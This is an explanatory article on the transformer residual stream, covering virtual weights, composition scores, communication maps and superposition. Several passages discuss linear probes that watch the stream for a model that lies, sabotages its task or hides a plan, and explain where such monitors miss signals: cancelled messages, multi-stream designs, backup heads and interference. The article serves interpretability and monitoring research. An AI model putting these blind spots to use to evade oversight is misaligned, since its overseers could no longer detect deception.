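# The residual stream as a shared channel in transformers, and what monitors can read from it

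## How the parts of a transformer share one vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the network takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel, and much of the later research on the insides of language models builds on that account. Other researchers have since attached detectors to the stream, hoping to catch a model that lies, sabotages its task or follows a plan it never writes out. If everything passes through the stream, a detector only has to watch the stream. Most of the evidence on whether this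 helps in practice is recent.

### The parts and the sum

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (about 50,000 in the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed) and an embedding matrix that holds one vector for each. A token's vector is the starting value of the stream at that position in the text. The vector keeps the same length throughout the network. It has 768 numbers, or dimensions, in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

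Each layer after the embedding has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from other positions in the text. The second is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes one number from the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

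Heads, neurons and embedding matrices all count as components. At any position and any height in the stack, the stream is exactly this sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out component by component:

x = e + p + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ

Here e is the token embedding, p is a vector that encodes the position in the text, and w₁ to wₖ are the vectors that earlier components have written at that position. Many models have no p term and instead feed position directly into the attention heads. Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses no positional embeddings at all, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Each component computes the vector it adds from the sum of the terms before it, so the computation is much more complex than the formula.

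Elhage and colleagues call the stream a "channel" because it "doesn't do any processing itself". The vector changes only when a component adds its output to it. This is unusual, since even ResNets, the image-recognition networks closest to transformers in design, apply a nonlinear function on their stream or at its entrance. In a transformer with all its layers removed, the embedding passes straight to the unembedding, so the model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The rest of a transformer's ability comes from what its components add to the stream.

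In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) state the stronger claim as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel through which components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. This follows because MLPs handle each position alone, heads read only stream vectors, and both write only by adding to the stream. The proposition does not cover the computation inside components. The stream receives only the resulting vector, not a neuron's raw activation or a head's attention pattern as such.

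### Up the layers and across the text

Information at one position passes from layer to layer because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. It moves between positions only through attention.

An attention head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights, applies one more linear map, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which positions to read from, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from the choice of what information to move, which depends on the values and the final map.

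One example comes from models with a single layer. The vocabulary has one token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but without the space the name splits into "R" and "alph". At a lone "R", some heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability that "alph" comes next. They read the information from the residual stream at the earlier token when it helps predict the next one.

A head in the tenth layer reads what each earlier position held after the ninth, so information can move only to later positions and higher layers. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only through the token the model outputs, which enters as text on the next run. A detector that reads only the latest position can therefore miss information that is in the stream twenty tokens back if no head has copied it forward yet.

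### Reading, writing and erasing

Parts of a transformer write to the residual stream by adding a vector to it, and read from it by applying a linear map. The simplest linear map is a dot product with a chosen direction, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If the direction has length 1, the dot product gives how far the stream extends along it. Two directions at right angles have a dot product of 0, so a message written along one doesn't affect a reading along the other.

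In a stream with four dimensions, direction a = (½, ½, −½, −½) could stand for "this text is in French" and direction b = (½, −½, ½, −½) for "the subject is plural". The two directions and the token embedding are all at right angles to one another. Component A writes 4a to the stream, and component B writes 2b. Component C then reads along a, and component D writes −4a, the negative of A's message.

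| Step | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Reading along a | Reading along b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| A writes 4a | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (3, 1, −3, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| B writes 2b | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (4, 0, −2, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| C reads along a | none | (4, 0, −2, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| D writes −4a | (−2, −2, 2, 2) | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

No single coordinate holds either message. The 4 in the first place of C's input combines contributions from the embedding, A and B, yet C recovers A's message exactly. Reading a message doesn't remove it, so any number of later components can read it too. As Liang and colleagues note, the stream keeps only the sum of the writes, so the total doesn't show which component wrote what.

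D could be a single neuron, since a neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, and D's two directions are opposites. D's write removes the French message and leaves the plural message unchanged. A detector placed above D would therefore miss the French message, even though C has already read it and may have acted on it.

The arithmetic is exact because the directions are perpendicular. Real models store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so other features add some error to each reading. Real heads also read and write through subspaces, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide, rather than single directions. How strongly one head's output affects a later head depends on how well the subspace the first writes to aligns with the subspace the second reads from. If the two subspaces are perpendicular, the first head does not directly affect the second.

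### How long a message lasts

Elhage and colleagues hold that information, once written, stays until another component deletes it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a signal from any component survives to all later layers. This is true of the terms in the sum, since A's write is still in the last row of the table, but not of the message, which D has cancelled.

It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Elhage and colleagues report only "hints" of it. Some MLP neurons write in a direction nearly opposite to the one they read, and some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and write back something close to its negative. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these components free up room in a crowded stream, and that some may delete information only under certain conditions. Weights like D's show that a neuron can erase information, but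 not how much it erases in ordinary use.

A message can also fade without any component deleting it. Modern transformers normalise the stream before each component reads it. In layer normalisation, the classic version, the model subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division can be folded into the component's weights. The division scales the whole vector by one number, so the relative sizes of messages stay the same.

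In the example, the standard deviation is about 2.24 after A writes, and a normalised reading along a gives 1.79. After B writes, the standard deviation is 2.45 and the same reading gives 1.63. B's write therefore weakens A's message to the next reader, even though B wrote nothing along a. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this effect over a full stack of layers, where every layer's output is added with equal weight, the stream grows with depth, and each layer's share of it shrinks. The developers of Kimi K3 call this dilution.

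### Models that depart from the plain sum

Kimi K3 does not use the plain sum because of dilution. In Kimi (2026), the model's launch announcement, the developers describe layers that selectively retrieve earlier representations "rather than accumulating them uniformly". *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. The input to each layer is a weighted average, α₀e + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ and so on, where each w is now a whole layer's output. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well each earlier output matches the layer's learned query vector. A version that uses fewer resources groups layers into blocks and averages over block totals. Since every layer has its own query, later layers do not all read the same vector, and a message can be prominent in the input to one layer but faint in the input to the next.

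DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, instead runs several streams in parallel in the model series described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each sublayer reads a weighted mix of the streams and writes back to each with a separate weight, and a further matrix blends the streams between steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its four streams. A typical sublayer effectively uses about two, but which two changes with depth. Restricting every sublayer to its two most heavily weighted streams for each token raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 12 to 14%, so the other streams also contribute. Blending matters mostly in the lower half of the network, where switching it off raised perplexity by 41%, compared with 1.9% in the upper half.

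In the upper half, information written to one stream mostly stays in that stream, so a detector attached to another could miss it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to multi-stream designs. Liang and colleagues also exclude these designs from their proposition.

### What a monitor reads, and how to score it

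The most common detector is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on stream vectors with known labels such as "honest" and "deceptive". It computes a score by taking the dot product of the stream vector with a learned direction and adding a constant. In the worked example, the probe would be a copy of C that writes nothing back to the stream, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe probing as a test of what information can be decoded from a model's activations. Finding that information can be decoded doesn't show that the model uses it.

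A shared channel may make a model easier to monitor. Liang and colleagues' proposition is that in a standard transformer, a judgement that forms in one layer and guides another has to cross the stream in between. But a probe must also read along the right direction, at the right layer and position, before the signal fades or some component cancels it. Only measurement can show how much the shared channel improves a probe's reliability, and three measures recur in the research.

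Recall is the share of bad cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Suppose a probe scores 100 deceptive conversations and 900 honest ones, and flags 80 of the deceptive ones and 9 of the honest ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%. If deception were much rarer, most of its flags would be false alarms. In a million conversations with 100 deceptive ones, the same probe would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag roughly 10,000 honest ones.

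Both numbers depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector raises a flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If two deceptive conversations score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the deceptive conversation scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC averages over every threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few bad cases at the low false-positive rates a busy system would need.

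## How one component's output reaches another

Training fixes the directions along which each component reads and writes, so researchers can use a model's weights alone to work out which connections between components are possible.

### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues call such a connection a virtual weight, which is the product of the later component's read matrix and the earlier component's write matrix. It acts like a direct connection between the two components, however many layers separate them. In the four-dimensional example above, A writes along a and D reads along a, so the virtual weight from A to D is the dot product of a with itself, which is 1. B writes along b, which is at right angles to a, so the virtual weight from B to D is 0.

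Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so the virtual weight between two neurons is a single number. Between two attention heads, the virtual weight is a matrix. In GPT-2 small this matrix is 768 by 768, but it can carry at most 64 independent directions because each head is only 64 dimensions wide.

A virtual weight covers only the direct path from A to D. A's output can also reach D through a third component that reads it and writes something new. If that component is a neuron, no fixed matrix describes the whole route, because the neuron's function is nonlinear. Normalisation, which divides by a single number, is a smaller complication. As Wang notes, the division doesn't change which writer a given reader picks up most strongly, but the unknown factors multiply over a path of several steps.

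### Three ways into an attention head

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and an earlier head's output can enter through any of them. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that output entering through the queries changes what the later head attends to, and output entering through the keys changes how a position matches incoming queries. Output entering through the values changes the information the later head moves. Researchers call these routes query, key and value composition.

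Key composition makes induction heads possible, which let a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes into the stream at "urs" that the token before it was "D". In the second layer, the induction head's key at "urs" includes this information, so it matches the head's query at the new "D". The head attends to "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

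The other two routes appear when GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (not the Wang of the communication map) traced by hand about two dozen heads behind this behaviour. A duplicate-token head writes into the stream that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads read this through their values and write it to the last position. There it enters the queries of the mover heads and lowers their attention to "John", so they copy "Mary" into the output.

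The query and key routes also follow from the algebra. Up to a constant, the attention score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Let u be the earlier head's output and r the rest of the stream, so that x = r + u at each position. The score is then exactly

rᵢᵀMrⱼ + rᵢᵀMuⱼ + uᵢᵀMrⱼ + uᵢᵀMuⱼ

Key composition is the term with u only at position j, and query composition is the term with u only at position i. The last term has u at both positions, and Wang proves that its normalised strength can't exceed that of either key composition or query composition.

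Value composition combines two movements of information into one. If one head copies information from the previous token and a later head copies that head's output from the previous token, together they copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. These pairs contributed little in their two-layer model, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

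### The coupling coefficient

To measure the strength of a connection, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for pairs of heads. Wang extends it to every kind of component and calls it the coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

R is the reader's matrix, W is the writer's matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of the weights' overall size, so C lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the write direction and the read direction.

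For wider components, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own gain. If pₖ is the share of the reader's total squared gain on its k-th direction, qₗ is the same share for the writer's l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions, then

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Suppose a writer has 90% of its squared gain along a and 10% along b, and a reader has half its squared gain along a and half along a direction perpendicular to both a and b. The writer and reader share only direction a, so C² is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and C is about 0.67.

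Unrelated components also overlap a little. The squared cosines between any direction and the d axes of the stream add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any given axis. C² is a weighted average of such terms, so its expected value is also 1/d, whatever the gains. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 1/d is about 0.0013, so C is about 0.036. In the open model Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions, C is about 0.016.

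Scores for heads look small even when the match is good. Two components that share the same 64 directions, with equal gain on each, have a C² of 1/64 and a C of 0.125. Wang therefore works out in theory what C² would be if one side of each pair were rotated at random, and counts how many standard deviations the real C² lies from the average of the rotated versions.

In the score's first use, a bug in the code led Elhage and colleagues to report that the induction heads in their two-layer model read from a single first-layer head. Their corrected diagram shows two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

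### Channels of one or two dimensions

The score worked less well on a real language model. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to GPT-2 small, where they already knew from the John and Mary circuit which pairs of heads interact. Those pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

Merullo and colleagues then used SVD to split each head's matrix into its 64 components, each of which writes along one direction, and scored the components separately. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a score with mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above head 8.6's average. The duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two components. These heads therefore communicate through only one or two dimensions of the 768-dimensional stream. The researchers found no component that stood out this way for key composition,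 which they tested with a previous-token head and an induction head.

To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues edited the weights. Their inhibition score is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-connected component of a single inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14%, though for one of the four heads it made little difference. When they instead kept only one component per inhibition head, the score was about 0.3 with the best-connected components and 0.04 with the highest-gain components, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. A probe aimed at the direction a head writes most strongly could therefore miss the signal the next head uses.

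Merullo and colleagues also controlled the message directly by replacing the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a vector along its channel. They varied the vector's length and sign over 200 sentences, half with each order of names. One sign made the mover head avoid the name that came first, and the other made it avoid the second, whichever names they were. The channel carries a position in the text, and the mover head finds the name there. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

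Such interventions can be misleading because changing a small subspace may affect the output in ways the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the channel's contents between sentences that differ only slightly. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. The channel is a main route for this information but probably not the only one. It also has limited capacity and becomes crowded when the model must recall items from a long list.

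### A map of every connection

Merullo and colleagues started from a circuit that others had already traced. Wang scores every pair of components in which the writer comes before the reader, without choosing a behaviour in advance. The communication maps cover heads, neurons and embedding matrices in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million candidate connections and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. On one consumer graphics card, building the map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

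Averaged over the three routes, 70 to 89% of the head pairs in each model lie more than two standard deviations from chance. In untrained models, only 2 to 3% of pairs lie that far out on each side. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs couple more strongly than chance through the keys and 34% couple more weakly. Through the values, 25% couple more strongly and 65% more weakly. Wang calls the pairs that couple more weakly than chance avoidant, because their subspaces are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be.

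Avoidance develops during training, after strong coupling does. By step 1,000, 61% of head pairs in Pythia-160m coupled above chance through the keys, and almost none coupled below chance. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and reached 27% of pairs by the end. Training therefore seems to keep many messages apart as well as connect heads. Wang doesn't explain why avoidance is most common in value composition.

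### Long-range, shared and private channels

Almost half of GPT-2 small's head pairs couple above chance, too many to draw as a useful graph. Wang therefore links two heads only if their score stands out among pairs with the same route and the same distance in layers. This keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections.

Many of the links connect heads that are far apart. About 6% of head pairs one to five layers apart have a link, compared with 11 to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. But the standard for counting a link changes with distance, so these figures show that exceptional pairs are more common at long range, not that coupling is stronger there. When pairs are compared with chance instead, the strongly coupled ones are concentrated among heads in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) that write to heads one to three layers later.

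Some channels are shared because the weights of many components read from them. In GPT-2 small, the heads and neurons of every layer read the token embedding more strongly than chance. Most heads in the lowest two layers also write output that many later components read. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position embedding, but almost all other heads avoid it.

The most private channels run between single neurons. Of GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs, 140,927 have a cosine above 0.2 and 2,066 have one above 0.5. If directions were random, about 14 pairs would reach 0.2 and none would reach 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of the 2,066 pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that the connections are in use, though two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same input.

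*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports weak signs that heads within a single layer read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. Even heads that all attend to the previous token largely write to different subspaces, so a probe trained on one head's output could miss the same kind of information written by another.

The number of channels that appear long-range or shared depends partly on the score used. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) criticizes the composition score for giving most weight to a few high-gain directions and often ranking distant pairs highly. It proposes the projection kernel, which measures only how much two subspaces overlap, regardless of gain. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two scores rank pairs similarly, with correlations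 of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

So the two methods disagree most about the strongest connections, which are the ones a map displays. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well each score's top-ranked pairs pick out heads known to take part in the John and Mary task. The projection kernel did better on average in GPT-2 small, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. That supports using the projection kernel to find this circuit, but gain still affects how much of a message gets through, which is why Wang keeps gain in the score.

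The projection kernel also identified head 4.7 in GPT-2 small as a possible relay. The head attends almost entirely to its own position, reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. The residual stream already carries the earlier heads' outputs to later layers, so Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open how much the relay adds.

### Removing a community of heads

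Wang's links divide most of GPT-2 small's heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community, with 30 heads, contains all five of the model's main induction heads and two of the three name movers. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, is the strongest writer into the keys of every induction head. Wang drew the communities without using any information about behaviour, so this agreement with the heads' known roles is good evidence that the links reflect real structure in the model.

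Wang next tested the model with the community disabled. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model can predict the copy only by looking back at the first half, so the improvement in prediction from the first half to the second measures in-context copying. Wang froze the output of each of the community's 30 heads at its average value, which keeps the head's usual constant contribution in the stream but removes anything that depends on the input. This eliminated 94.7% of the improvement, while freezing random sets of 30 heads in the same layers eliminated a median of 1.9%.

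Freezing the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of copying, and freezing the other 25 destroyed 72.9%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two groups partly depend on each other. Larger models had more backup. In GPT-2 medium, the top five induction heads accounted for 4.7% of copying, while the whole community accounted for 93.4%. A monitor that reads only a few known heads could therefore miss a behaviour that other heads can also carry out. Reading the stream avoids choosing heads, but it helps only if the backup heads write along directions the monitor reads. Wang did not test whether they do.

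The results for six models, with fresh random controls, are less uniform:

| Model | Heads frozen | Copying destroyed | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
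| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original. The GPT-Neo results don't support the map, because freezing random heads did nearly as much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that the same-layer control had to include 222 of the community's own heads, which makes the other control more informative. The clearest evidence comes from the two smaller GPT-2 models.

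### Deleting two directions

Wang also used the map to look for important directions in the stream. The method adds up how strongly each direction couples to all the heads and embedding matrices, giving each matrix equal weight, and keeps the ten directions with the highest totals. It then selects the two of these that carry the most position information relative to token information. For the Pythia models, which have no position embedding, Wang estimated the position information from activations, so the method doesn't rely on weights alone for those models.

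Removing the stream's component along these two directions before every layer and before the unembedding reduced copying by 82 to 96% in six models, while removing two random directions reduced it by at most 3%. The table compares Wang's directions with the two directions along which the middle-layer activations vary most. Damage to ordinary text is the rise in prediction loss, measured in nats. One extra nat means the probability the model gives the correct token falls, on average, by a factor of about 2.7.

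| Model | Wang's two directions: copying destroyed | Ordinary text | Most variable two directions: copying destroyed | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | +1.6 | 87.4% | +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | +3.4 | 88.5% | +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | +1.3 | 86.6% | +3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | +8.1 | 42.0% | +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | +9.7 | 78.0% | +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | +8.6 | 84.5% | +8.2 |

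Copying clearly depends on these directions, but so does much else. Guessing at random from 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves the Pythia models with little ability to predict text, and their failure to copy is part of that general collapse. The damage to GPT-2 is more selective, though even a rise of 1.6 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a fifth. Freezing the 30-head community in GPT-2 small destroyed slightly more copying but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats.

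### Possible channels and actual traffic

Wang describes the map as showing potential connections. A virtual weight shows what a reader would receive if the writer were active, but not when the writer is active or how much the result matters. Merullo and colleagues encountered this limitation when they searched the weights for new connections to mover head 9.9. The strongest connection came from head 8.3, which attends to words that could plausibly come next. It gave about 35% of its attention to "book" after a verb such as "reading", and about 5% after an unsuitable verb. But when they added a vector along the connecting direction to the stream, the mover head's attention to the word that 8.3 had attended to rose only from 9% to 12% on average, with inconsistent results across examples.

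Measuring the information that passes between components requires running the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces why each attention head attends where it does on a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable parts and draws a graph of the steps that led to a particular output. These methods show which channels a prompt uses, while a map based on the weights also includes channels that no tested prompt has used.

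Some large virtual weights may not be meaningful channels. Superposition makes the directions of unrelated features overlap, which adds to the virtual weights between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a feature in a language model whose meaningful and accidental connections have overlapping ranges of size, so no size cutoff separates them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this problem a central obstacle to describing a whole model's circuits from its weights, and say it was their main reason for studying individual prompts instead.

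The evidence also comes from small, old models. The largest that Wang mapped has 6.9 billion parameters and dates from 2023, and the ablations tested only copying. Newer designs make the scores harder to calculate. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens, and Merullo and colleagues could not compute clean query and key scores for them. Wang's formula omits this rotation, so the Pythia scores for the query and key routes appear to be exact only at a distance of zero. Many recent models also share key and value matrices between heads, which produced many tied scores when Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for hub heads in Qwen2-0.5B.

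A further problem is that the weights in Kimi K3's average over earlier layers depend on the input, so the component whose output a layer reads most strongly can change from one token to the next.

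## How the stream holds more features than it has dimensions

A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and they also have to represent topics, grammar, facts and tone. They appear to fit these features into the stream through superposition, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

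### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

Allowing directions to be only nearly perpendicular hardly helps in two or three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions it makes room for an enormous number of them. For example, if two directions in d dimensions have coordinates that are each 1/√d or −1/√d, with random signs, their dot product is typically only about 1/√d in size. For d = 4,096, that puts them about one degree from perpendicular.

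Large overlaps between random directions are very rare. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use a standard inequality to show that two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs among m directions, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most m²exp(−dμ²/2). If this bound is below 1, there must be at least one set of m directions in which no overlap exceeds μ. With d = 4,096, that guarantees about 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2, and doubling d squares these numbers.

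The overlaps can't all be tiny, though. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a 1974 bound showing that when a space of d dimensions holds many more than d directions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√d or more, however they are arranged.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other only when they are active together, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the stream. Most features are inactive at most tokens (few tokens relate to Martin Luther King, for instance), and this sparsity makes it worthwhile to pack in more features than the stream has dimensions.

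### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when packing occurs. Each input is a list of m made-up feature values. A value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of d numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

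x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. The vector b holds one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network keeps depends on their sparsity. When features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never keeps more features than it has dimensions.

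The loss explains why. For the version without ReLU it is roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

with the second sum over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the second rises as their directions overlap. With a ReLU and a single active feature at full strength, each term of the second sum becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then cost nothing, and a slightly negative b removes small positive ones too.

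Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p. It can store one feature and always output the average for the other, for an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. This makes no error unless both are active, and its expected squared error is p²/3. At p = 0.8, storing only one feature is better (0.107 against 0.213), while at p = 0.1, storing both is about nine times better (0.0033 against 0.031). The best choice switches abruptly at p = 4/7, where the two errors are equal. Elhage and colleagues also found such a jump in trained networks, at a point that depends on the features' relative importance as well.

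It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat polygons are partly a quirk of their set-up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that sparsity is not a universal criterion for packing. In a related model with a quadratic output, the criterion is instead the fourth moment of each feature's values, which is high for sparse features but depends on the whole distribution.

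### What a reader faces

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and their directions are random and of length 1. A component or probe that reads along direction aᵢ gets

reading = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)

where zᵢ is the strength of the feature it is looking for and the sum runs over the other active features. Each dot product averages 0 and has a variance of 1/d. The variances of k independent terms add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

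In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.16 with 100 active features and 0.49 with 1,000. A natural threshold for detecting a feature is 0.5, halfway between the values for absent and present. With 100 active features, this threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and interference alone crosses it about 0.07% of the time. With 1,000, it is about one standard deviation above zero, and the false-alarm rate rises to 16%. The reader misses a feature that is present about as often, because interference is as likely to be negative as positive.

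These rates assume that interference follows a bell curve. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested this assumption with 40,000 simulated readings per setting, in spaces of 64 to 512 dimensions. The bell-curve estimates closely matched the simulated failure rates where failures were rare.

Averaging over tokens helps if the feature stays active and the interference changes. Over T tokens with independent interference, the variance falls to k/(dT). But neighbouring tokens share topic, language and style, so many of the same features interfere at each token. If the interference at any two tokens has a correlation of ρ, the variance is (k/d)(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T, which never falls below ρk/d.

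| Active features | Tokens averaged | Standard deviation | False alarms at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.49 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10, independent interference | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 10, correlation 0.5 | 0.37 | 8.6% |

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging over more tokens cannot reduce the false-alarm rate below 7.6%. Averaging can also hide a brief signal, since a feature active at only one token in ten contributes 0.1 to the average, well under the threshold.

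### Related features overlap more

The calculation also assumes that features have random directions, which isn't true of related features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a version of the toy model on real text. Its features were 10,000 common words, each present in or absent from a passage. The network gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so that "December" in a passage helped it reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. This arrangement was most pronounced when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as is common for language models.

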